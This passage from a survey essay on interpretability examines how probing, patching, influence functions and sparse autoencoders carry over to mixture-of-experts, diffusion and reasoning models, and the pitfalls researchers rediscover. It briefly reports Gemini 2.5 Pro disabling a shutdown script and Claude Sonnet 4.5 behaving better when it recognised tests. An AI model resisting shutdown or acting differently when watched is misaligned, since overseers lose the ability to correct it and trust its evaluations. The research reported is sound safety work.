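Patching has a different problem. Barez and colleagues point out that changing an activation in one layer can change which experts run in later layers. Suppose the router sends an activation h to expert 1, which returns 3h, if h is positive, and otherwise to expert 2, which returns h. In the altered run, h = −1 and the output is −1. A patch in an earlier layer raises h to 1, so the router switches to expert 1 and the output becomes 3, a gain of 4. If the experimenter holds the router's choice fixed, the output is 1 and the gain is 2. In mediation analysis, routing is a mediator, and researchers reporting a patching result need to state whether they let it change.

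*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) shows how to separate the two effects. The router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so the hidden state divides into a part that affects the choice of experts and a part that cannot affect it. Patching only the second part leaves the routing in that layer unchanged, although the routing in later layers may still change.

The same study found that single experts respond to unrelated concepts, but that the sequence of experts a token passes through is much more specific. The researchers traced 500 colons used in three grammatical roles, and each role produced its own paths. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary feedforward blocks, especially when the router selects a smaller share of the experts. Both results can hold because an expert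 can contain many specific neurons and still respond to unrelated concepts as a whole. It therefore matters whether a claim that mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret is about neurons, experts or paths.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports interventions on single experts of an unusually simple kind, each able to write in only one direction of the residual stream. The paper describes such experts as specific to one concept by construction, but classifies only 15% of them as specialists, in categories such as time, geography and finance. Intervening on experts steered the model's output about as well with an ordinary linear router as with the paper's own design. It is unclear how far these results extend to commercial models, whose experts are full feedforward blocks. *RouterInterp* (2026) presents a method for explaining routing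 decisions, to be used alongside existing methods for other parts of the model.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model revises many positions over repeated passes, so the activation at a given layer and position has a different value on every pass. With 32 layers and 100 positions, there are 3,200 places to patch in a single pass and 204,800 over 64 passes. An ablation must also specify which passes it applies to, because a later pass may restore information removed in an earlier one. Many experiments measure the logit of the next token, but this score needs a new definition for diffusion models, which may fix the answer tokens on any pass, before or after the words around them.

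Pairing two runs is harder too. On the Mary-and-John task, one run may have filled in the name by the third pass while the other still has a blank there. A patch between them would transfer this difference in progress along with the difference in names. An experimenter could force both runs to fill the positions in the same order, but at least one might behave unnaturally as a result.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a diffusion model whose design is mostly that of a standard transformer. Many existing tools were therefore expected to work on it, but the logit lens was hard to get working well on middle layers between passes, for unknown reasons. The paper leaves open the problem of patching across passes and the conjecture that some parts of the model specialise in early passes and others in late ones. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion language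 models. These networks break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Experiments on diffusion models could also test the explanation that Sen Sharma and colleagues gave for their results in Mamba. If models look up facts at the end of the subject because they process text from left to right, a diffusion model, which has access to the words on both sides, should not need to look them up there.

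### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are usually transformers, so the methods run on them without changes. But these models often generate thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Two runs on similar questions soon produce different texts of different lengths, so positions in one no longer correspond to positions in the other. An experimenter who patches an activation also has to decide whether to keep the text that follows or let the model write a new one. Keeping the text measures the direct effect of the patch, while regenerating it also includes the effect that passes through the text.

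Paul Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used the sentence as the unit of analysis. At each point in the model's reasoning, they let it continue 100 times, then compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. The difference in meaning matters because a model that loses a sentence may write the same idea again, much as later layers can make up for a removed head. The most influential sentences tended to make a plan or go back on an earlier step. The team also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how later sentences changed, which is attention knock-out with larger units.

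Sampling limits the precision of such experiments. If 70 of 100 continuations reach the right answer when a sentence is included and 40 of 100 do when it is left out, the sentence's effect is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. Effects below about 13 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and a long text may contain many sentences with effects that small.

Probes need less change. Anqi Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations at each intermediate answer to predict whether that answer was correct. Stopping the model once the probe rated an answer as very likely correct saved 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2025) steered reasoning models with differences between average activations, making them backtrack more or less often. Both results concern what a model does at one point in its text,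 and behaviours that develop over the whole text are harder to analyse.

### Methods and model types

In the table, "not checked" means only that the studies above don't cover the combination, and someone may well have tried it. The table omits learning curves, which need only a model's outputs.

| Method | State-space and recurrent | Mixture-of-experts | Diffusion | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
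| Probing | Shown | Not checked | Not checked | Shown |
| Logit and tuned lens | Shown | Not checked | Logit lens worked poorly between passes | Not checked |
| Ablation and knock-out | Adapted: silences a token for all later ones | Needs a rule for experts that do not run | Needs a choice of passes | Adapted: whole sentences |
| Activation patching | Shown | Needs a rule for changes in routing | Open across passes | Needs a choice between fixed and rewritten text |
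| Steering | Shown, often with smaller effects | Shown on very simple experts | Not checked | Shown |
| Fact editing | Shown, on other matrices | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Attention and relevance maps | Adapted, with repairs | Not checked | Not checked | Adapted: whole sentences |
| Influence functions and curvature | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

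## Why the methods carried over, access requirements and rival explanations

All six methods moved from small models to networks with billions of weights, and several have since moved to Mamba and mixture-of-experts models. Other methods from the same years did not carry over. One explanation is that the six require very little from a model. Koh and Liang wrote that their version of influence functions needs "only oracle access to gradients and Hessian-vector products", which means that a researcher who can obtain these quantities need not know how the network is built.

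### What each method requires

The table lists what a researcher must read, change and compute to use each method in its usual form.

| Method | Read | Change | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Outputs | Activations or weights of one part | One run per removal |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | Nothing | Gradients, and Hessian-vector products or a substitute |
| Curvature analysis | Weights and sample data | Nothing | Hessian-vector products, or the loss after trial steps |
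| Learning curves | Outputs | Amount of training data | Training runs at several data sizes |
| Probing | Activations | Nothing | A small classifier, trained on labelled inputs |
| Causal intervention | Activations on two inputs, and outputs | Activations | One run per swap |

Almost every neural network meets these requirements, whatever its architecture, because training already produces most of what the table lists. Backpropagation runs the network forward, stores the activations, computes a loss and works back to a gradient for every weight. Pearlmutter's Hessian-vector products need little more. Since a network computes its output in stages, a researcher can also stop after any stage and overwrite that stage's result. If access explains why the methods carried over, a method that needs only these things should run on any later network trained by gradient descent, while one that relies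 on a part specific to one design should stop running when developers drop that part.

The essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* uses similar reasoning to decide which safety research will still apply to future AI. Assuming more about future systems lets researchers find out more about them, but makes it more likely that an assumption turns out false. The essay proposes assuming only that future systems will be neural networks, which it considers safer than assuming anything about their higher-level behaviour, such as that they will maximise some expected utility. One reader objected that the most capable systems may eventually be something else, such as a program that an AI wrote by hand. Such a program would have no gradients or Hessian, but ablation would still work on it, since Newell had hand-built speech systems in mind when he brought the word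 into AI.

### Methods tied to a part

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. They counted how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Some forget gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, were almost always above 0.9, so their cells could hold a value for a long time. No forget gate was almost always below 0.1. Most gates in the first layer stayed between 0.1 and 0.9, which the researchers struggled to explain.

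Counting saturated forget gates is a crude measure of memory. A gate that stays at 0.999 and one that stays at 0.95 both count as saturated, but over 100 characters the first keeps 90% of a value and the second keeps less than 1%. The method can't be applied to a standard transformer, which has no forget gate.

The same study includes two analyses that do not depend on gates. The first examined individual memory cells, some of which were easy to interpret. One cell tracked the length of the line, and another stayed on inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back only 100. The second compared the LSTM with a model that counts short character sequences and uses only the previous 20 characters. On the novel, the best LSTM had a lower loss (1.082) than the counting model (1.195). A researcher could repeat the first analysis on any network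 with activations and the second on any model that predicts text.

Hupkes and colleagues also counted saturated gates in the GRU they studied with diagnostic classifiers. They found that some cells acted as memory much of the time, while several often ignored the previous state, but they remarked that such statistics are not easy to interpret. Within two years researchers were using probes on transformers, while gate counts remained limited to recurrent networks. That fits the access explanation, but the counts had also revealed less about the GRU than the classifiers had, so researchers might have abandoned them anyway.

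A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network has one weight for each colour at each pixel it covers, so it can be displayed as a small picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, point out that researchers could rarely do this beyond the first layer, because later filters act on the outputs of other filters. Their solution, the deconvnet, runs the network backwards from one chosen activation to the pixels. The hard step is max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region. If a region holds 1, 5, 2 and 3, the next layer receives 5 but not its position. The deconvnet therefore records the position of each maximum, called a switch, during the forward pass and uses it to return the 5 to the second position when running backwards.

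The pictures showed that the first two layers of a leading image network had poor filters, partly because the first layer moved across the image four pixels at a time. After Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and the steps shorter, the network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 16.5% of photographs, down from 18.2%.

A year later, in *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) replaced max pooling with ordinary convolutions that move two pixels at a time. Their best small network had an error of 9.08% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.74% for the same design with pooling. But without pooling, the deconvnet had no switches to use. It still drew clear patterns for the three lowest layers and nothing recognisable for the higher ones.

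Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed to replace the deconvnet, starts from the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the pixels and changes how it passes back through each ReLU. Suppose three units had inputs of 2, −1 and 3, and the gradients arriving from above are −4, 5 and 6. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at the unit with the negative input and returns −4, 0 and 6. The deconvnet blocks negative gradients and returns 0, 5 and 6. Guided backpropagation applies both rules and returns 0, 0 and 6. Its pictures were sharp with or without switches, though Springenberg and colleagues judged this by eye. It needed less access than the deconvnet but still relied on ReLU, which many later networks have replaced with smoother functions.

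Zeiler and Fergus also analysed their networks in three ways that don't use the deconvnet's switches. They slid a grey square over the image and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. They removed layers and retrained, which raised the error from 40.5% to 45.4% without two middle layers, to 44.8% without the two large layers near the output, and to 71.3% without all four. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, as Alain and Bengio did three years later, calling the classifiers probes. On a set of photographs in 101 categories, the classifier's accuracy rose from 44.8% at the first layer to 86.2% at the fifth. Researchers now use all three methods on transformers. Because the same people ran all four analyses on similar networks in the same year, neither their fame nor the method's age can explain why the deconvnet fared worse.

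*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) borrows from several picture methods used on convolutional networks, including gradient maps and searches for the photographs that most strongly activate a unit, and reports that they help with vision transformers too. These methods need gradients and activations, which transformers also have.

### Attention weights read as explanations

Attention is a harder case for the access explanation because transformers kept it. Before transformers, a text classifier was often an LSTM with a single attention layer on top. This layer gave each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier made its prediction from the weighted average of the LSTM's states. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the sentence and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction.

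*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two things that should hold if attention weights explain a model's predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found weights concentrated on quite different words, such as "was", that left the prediction unchanged at 0.01.

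They also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention averages them. There the correlations were about 0.65 on both tasks. A likely reason is that an LSTM's state at one word also contains information about its neighbours. In a two-word sentence, for example, both LSTM states might be −1 because each has absorbed the negative tone of the whole sentence. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give an average of −1, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If each state instead depends only on its own word, with −1 for "waste" and 0 for "movie", the same two sets of weights give −0.9 and −0.1. A researcher can read the weights equally well in both networks, but only the second network's weights indicate which word mattered.

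Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A film review has 179 tokens on average and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the weights can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

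"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested an LSTM with all its attention weights fixed at the same value. On distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention hardly matters on that task, so the task can't show whether attention explains anything. On predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper then imposed different sets of weights on a plain network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. This suggests that the LSTM's weights carried some information about which words matter. But on a similar task about anaemia, the deliberately different weights did as well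 as the originals, scoring 0.932 against 0.931.

Neither study covers transformers, where the same problem is probably worse. A transformer has many attention heads in many layers, and after the first layer the vector at each position mixes information from other words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using input saliency methods instead of attention for this purpose, since they directly estimate how much each input word affects the output. Many of these methods need only gradients or outputs. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate about attention as unlikely to end soon.

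The access explanation correctly predicts that people can still draw attention maps, and researchers have found a way to draw them even for Mamba. It does not predict whether the maps reliably show which inputs the model used, which was already in doubt for LSTMs.

### Simplicity, automatic differentiation and survivorship

Some AI safety researchers argue instead that simple, general ideas outlive the framework they began in. They often cite Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Her proof covered classical physics and did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle did. By analogy, ablation lasted because one can ask of anything what happens when a part is removed.

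Experience with language models gives this some support. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first and discusses an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become good at recognising when it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests dropped to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on.

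Simple methods usually also have low access requirements, so most cases don't show which property explains why a method carried over, but two cases do. Counting how often a gate is above 0.9 is about as simple as an analysis gets, yet it did not carry over to transformers. Influence functions with EK-FAC are complicated, yet they run on language models. Access requirements correctly predict both outcomes, while simplicity predicts neither. Simplicity does better at explaining which questions last. People still want to know how far back a language model remembers, though on transformers they answer this without counting gates.

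Automatic differentiation, software that works out derivatives from a model's code, is another possible explanation. Koh and Liang remark that systems such as TensorFlow make their calculations easy, since "users need only specify L", the loss. The influence formula and the exact Hessian-vector product were both available by 1994, but influence functions did not catch on in machine learning until 2017. The lack of such software probably explains much of that delay. It explains little about ablation or learning curves, which need no derivatives and were already being used on networks around 1990. Software support can also affect the choice of method. Because fast attention routines often lack second derivatives, Kalra and colleagues turned to a measure of sharpness that needs only losses. Automatic differentiation is perhaps best treated as part of the access explanation, because it made one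 of the access requirements easier to meet.

The most awkward rival explanation is survivorship bias. Six old methods picked because people still use them on language models will necessarily run on language models, so we also need to know how many equally general methods people have forgotten. At least one is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik devised in the mid-1990s. It queries a trained network and builds a decision tree that imitates the network's answers. TREPAN needs little more than those answers, yet researchers seldom apply it to large language models, presumably because no tree small enough to read could imitate one. Meeting the access requirements is therefore not enough to keep a method in use.

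A census would separate these explanations better than examples can. Someone could list every analysis method that appeared at the main conferences between 2013 and 2016, for example, and record what each one needs, while a different person finds out which ones researchers still use. Suppose there were 60 general methods and 40 tied to a particular model part, and ten survived. If survival were luck, about six of the survivors should be general. If all ten were general, that would favour the access explanation, since luck would produce that result less than one time in a hundred. Recording the length of each method's code and whether it uses derivatives would also test the other two rival explanations. The comparisons within single papers by Karpathy, Hupkes and Zeiler are a small version of this, but there are only three, and they were easy to pick knowing how things had turned out.

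If access requirements explain which methods carried over, a method that depends on a particular model component should become usable again when a later architecture includes a similar one. Mamba's state update multiplies the old state by a matrix that depends on the input, much as an LSTM's forget gate does. Counting how often those multipliers are close to 1 should therefore be possible, and might interest people again. The rival explanations, simplicity and luck, give no particular reason to expect this.

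### Running and being right

The access explanation, if correct, covers only why a method runs on a new model. Whether the results are right depends on assumptions that the table does not list. Influence functions, for example, assume that the loss has a single minimum. Adding one hidden unit to a linear model is enough to break that assumption, even though the gradients are still available. Ablating one part at a time assumes that the rest of the network behaves as it did before.

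Every layer in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so a researcher can remove almost any layer and still get a sensible output to measure. The running sum also makes those measurements less valid because it allows self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the one removed. Google DeepMind lists self-repair among the reasons its team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks, because it prevents causal interventions from giving clean information.

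Methods with general requirements also fail less visibly. A gate count gives no number on a transformer, and a deconvnet without switches produces obviously useless pictures. But an influence function returns a ranked list of training examples for any network, and the list does not show whether removing those examples would matter. Basu and colleagues challenged influence functions for deep networks three years after Koh and Liang's paper, and the retraining tests of 2026 came three years after the method was scaled to language models with 52 billion parameters.

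A defender of the access explanation can answer that people run a method first and repair its assumptions later. This happened with pruning, where GPTQ measures a different error, for which the approximations of 1989 are exact. Bae and colleagues similarly found a quantity that influence functions do estimate well. Access made these repairs possible, but in both cases somebody had to notice the problem and change what the method measures, and the new quantity was not the one users had originally wanted.

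### Whether findings stay behind

The case for methods over findings assumes that findings rarely outlast the models they describe, and some evidence supports this. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the internal representations of the two kinds of image model and found striking differences, including that a vision transformer's representations are much more alike from layer to layer than a convolutional network's. Such a comparison needs only activations, so the same procedure ran on both designs and gave different findings.

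A popular example in AI safety is Chris Olah's team, which spent years identifying features and circuits in image networks before turning to transformers. Critics said the team had to start almost from nothing and would have to do so again at the next change of design. Others replied that the team had made rapid progress on transformers, probably because its skills and the idea that networks contain circuits had carried over. The two sides are partly talking about different things. A curve detector in an image network reveals little about a language model. What did carry over was the habit of looking for small groups of parts that cooperate, which is neither a finding nor a procedure. It is harder to say whether that habit sped the team up, because nobody can compare the team with a version of itself that hadn't done the earlier work.

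Some findings carry over as well. Induction heads are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, such a head helps the model continue the next "Harry" with "Potter". According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), the discovery of these heads in transformers led to better state-space models, including H3. The finding was useful for those models because it described an ability that a good language model needs, whichever parts provide it.

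Findings about the task or the data seem to last longer than findings about a model's parts, though this is only a guess from a handful of cases. Text repeats itself, so any good predictor gains from copying. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that facts are available at the last word of the subject in Mamba, as in transformers, even though Mamba has no feedforward layers to look them up. Hestness and colleagues reported that the exponent of a learning curve depends more on the kind of data than on the model's design.

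Google DeepMind takes a stricter view, arguing that most insights into models far from future systems are not directly useful and mainly show which methods work. Its own team found representations in language models that indicate whether the model knows anything about a person or thing. It values that result more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can discover things than for what it reveals about false answers. But a demonstration that a method gives accurate results on some network is itself a finding about that network. If findings about small or old models are weak evidence about new ones, so are demonstrations that a method works on those models.

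### Access lost without a change of design

In their usual form, the six methods in the table all require access to a model's internals. In 2026, outsiders still use the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly by sending text and reading the reply, which isn't enough to run these methods. They can still delete parts of a prompt and compare the answers, which is similar to Zeiler and Fergus's experiment with the grey square.

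Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that being able only to query an AI system and see its outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who can read the weights, activations and gradients can run stronger attacks on the model and interpret it more thoroughly, and fine-tuning it may reveal abilities that normal use does not. The researchers also called for access to training data, code and documentation, and discussed ways to provide all this without leaking the weights, such as letting auditors work on secure sites.

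Google DeepMind describes two investigations that show what outsiders can and cannot do. In the first, its team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They needed to see the model's reasoning, but not its activations or gradients. The second is the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers had to add a vector to the activations, which an outsider could not have done.

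Published weights are enough for only some of these methods. With them, anyone can run ablations, probes and causal interventions, and measure curvature on their own text. Influence functions also need the training data, which many developers of open models keep private, and learning curves need a series of training runs. Pythia and OLMo-2 are exceptions, since their developers released the data and snapshots from training. Even for OLMo-2, Kalra and colleagues had to reconstruct the optimiser's state. Limited access is partly why so much influence research uses models that the researchers trained themselves, or comes from inside a company. Google DeepMind attributes some of the success of Anthropic's interpretability team to being among the first to examine the internals of new models, and to having private records of those models' reinforcement learning.

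Even the developers of a reasoning model lack one thing that some analysis methods require, a useful gradient of the final answer through the tokens the model chooses along the way. An early activation affects the answer partly through those tokens, but the choice of a token changes abruptly. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2.0, "no" has 1.5, and the model picks the higher. Raising the score of "no" by 0.3 leaves the text unchanged, while raising it by 0.6 changes the word and possibly everything after it. The gradient through that choice is zero on both sides of the switch and undefined at it. Real models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a researcher can estimate the average effect, but only by generating many texts. Google DeepMind gives this as the reason standard techniques often break on reasoning models, most of which are ordinary transformers.

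## Old pitfalls found again after a change of model family

Analysts often had to rediscover a method's known weaknesses after moving it to a new kind of model. For example, they left out a control in which the same analysis is run on an untrained network with random weights. If both networks give about the same result, that result is little evidence of what the trained network learned. Researchers ran into this problem with recurrent networks and image networks in 2018, and again with transformers in 2025.

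### Random encoders and saliency maps, 2018 and 2019

In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) wrote ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector. They tested three kinds of encoder trained in eight ways, as well as encoders with random weights above the word vectors. Probes on the random encoders did surprisingly well. In the same year, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that a random LSTM did strikingly well on grammatical labelling, but its advantage disappeared when they gave the probe less training data. That suggests the probe had been memorising words, the problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed a year later.

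Random weights do little harm because a linear probe on a random layer can do exactly as well as one on the word vectors. Suppose a probe reads a property from a word vector x with the score w·x, and a random layer turns x into h = Rx. A random square matrix R almost always has an inverse, so the score equals w·R⁻¹h, which is also a linear function of h.

In *No Training Required* (2019), random encoders were very competitive with trained encoders on those of the ten tasks that mostly depend on spotting certain words, such as finding the tense of a verb or whether the subject is plural. On many of the other tasks, the simplest random encoder, which projects each word vector at random and ignores word order, fell well behind the random recurrent encoders and often did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

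Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) applied the control to saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels behind an image network's answer. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues had judged by eye, barely changed when the upper layers became random. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. A user who saw a sharp outline of a bird could easily have concluded that the network had recognised the bird.

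### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers, 2025

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, in order to break each activation into parts that people can interpret. For an activation x it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping few latents active. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, the activation (3, 4) needs only the third latent, at a value of 5. There are usually many times more latents than numbers in the activation, because researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions.

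Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. For the auto-interpretability score, a language model reads the texts that most activate a latent and writes a description of it. A model then predicts from the description where the latent is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

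- the trained model;
- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurred, so that the inputs carried no consistent information.

In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the auto-interpretability curves for the trained model and the three versions with random weights overlapped. Only the version with meaningless inputs scored near chance. In the smallest models, however, random weights produced clearly lower scores.

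Random layers may pass on the structure of the text. If an activation is x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z has few non-zero entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. Only the directions change, so an autoencoder can find the same sparse pattern z. Real layers are not linear, and in small experiments random networks also seemed to make dense inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more.

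The entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens did separate the trained models from the random ones. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The autoencoders had learned different things from the trained and random models, but the usual score did not reflect this.

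### Randomised autoencoders, 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. One baseline fixed the latents' directions at random values (frozen decoder). Another fixed the weights that determine when each latent becomes active (frozen encoder). A third let the directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or higher (soft-frozen decoder).

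In the summary of results, the best baseline for each measure scores 0.87 against 0.90 for trained autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a profession, and guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing swaps latents between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checks that one fact changes while the others stay the same. The table shows one autoencoder design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures.

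| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoders on every metric. Across three experimental designs with different layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly ahead in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

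The strongest baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can move far enough to learn part of a concept. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, but the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the sparse probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Partial learning therefore probably does not explain all of the baseline's performance.

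Another reason some of the close results mean little is that none of the methods was doing much editing. The causal editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. At a later layer of the same model, the trained autoencoder scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

### Poor scores or poor features

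Both groups reject the conclusion that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not prove an autoencoder has found computations the model learned, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods. On this view, the features may be real and the scores too crude to show it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) gives evidence that the scores are crude. He tested six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection. At some settings, scores on two of them fell as an autoencoder trained for longer, which would make an untrained one look better than a trained one. He also ran each evaluation five times on one unchanged autoencoder. For sparse probing with one latent, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least about 0.035. The gap between 0.721 and 0.692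 in the table is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs. A variant that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 could detect differences of 0.004, so rerunning the frozen baselines on it would be a fairer test.

If this defence is right and the scores are too poor to count against the features, they are also too poor to count in their favour, and much of the case for newer autoencoder designs rests on these scores. Artificial data allows a more direct check because the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real activations may be easier or harder, but good reconstruction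 does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

### Other pitfalls, by date

The untrained-network control is one of several cases, and the table lists the others. The last two come from Saphra and colleagues. The dates are approximate because someone may have noticed a problem earlier.

| Pitfall | First documented | Met again | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of a system makes up for damage | Rat brains, 1929 | Language models, 2023 | 94 |
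| Items that do the same job hide one another (masking) | Tests for outliers, 1936 | Attention heads, 2022 | 86 |
| Deleting the smallest weights removes important ones | Digit networks, 1989 | Large language models, 2023 | 34 |
| Leaving the floor out of a learning curve distorts the forecast | Digit classifiers, fitted with a floor, 1993 | Scaling laws, 2020 | 27 |
| Activations hold information that the network does not use | A recurrent network, 2017 | BERT, 2021 | 4 |
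| A flexible tool does the network's task itself | Probes on an LSTM, 2019 | Maps for causal intervention, 2025 | 6 |
| Attention weights can misstate which inputs mattered | LSTM classifiers, 2019 | Mamba, 2024 | 5 |
| Automatic scores disagree with human judgement | Translation, 2006 | Language models, 2023 | 17 |
| Systems produce fluent output at the expense of accuracy | Translation, 2011 | Language models, 2023 | 12 |

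Nobody could have found self-repair in a language model before there were language models, so the long gaps don't necessarily reflect forgetting. A more informative measure is how long a method was used on the new models before somebody noticed the problem. Researchers removed attention heads from transformers in 2019 and noticed backup heads in 2022. OpenAI fitted scaling laws without a floor in 2020, and DeepMind added one in 2022. Large studies of sparse autoencoders on language models began in 2023, and the comparison with large random transformers came in 2025. By this measure the delay is usually two or three years, long enough for a good deal of work to build on unchecked results.

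### Reasons for rediscovery

Researchers who study similar problems in separate communities may not read one another. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) traced several meanings of "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The strictest requires a causal claim, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The word also names a community that formed alongside the older one in natural language processing, and they attribute the confusion over the word to this divide. Similar methods also go by different names, such as "probe" and "diagnostic classifier", or "interchange intervention" and "activation patching".

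The reference lists of the two autoencoder studies fit this explanation. Heap and colleagues cite the saliency-map study as a precedent for their check, but none of the three studies of random sentence encoders. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, but neither the saliency-map study nor the encoder studies. The encoder studies are the closest to the autoencoder studies, since they also looked for concepts in the activations of language networks. These are only two papers, though, and researchers may know work that they do not cite.

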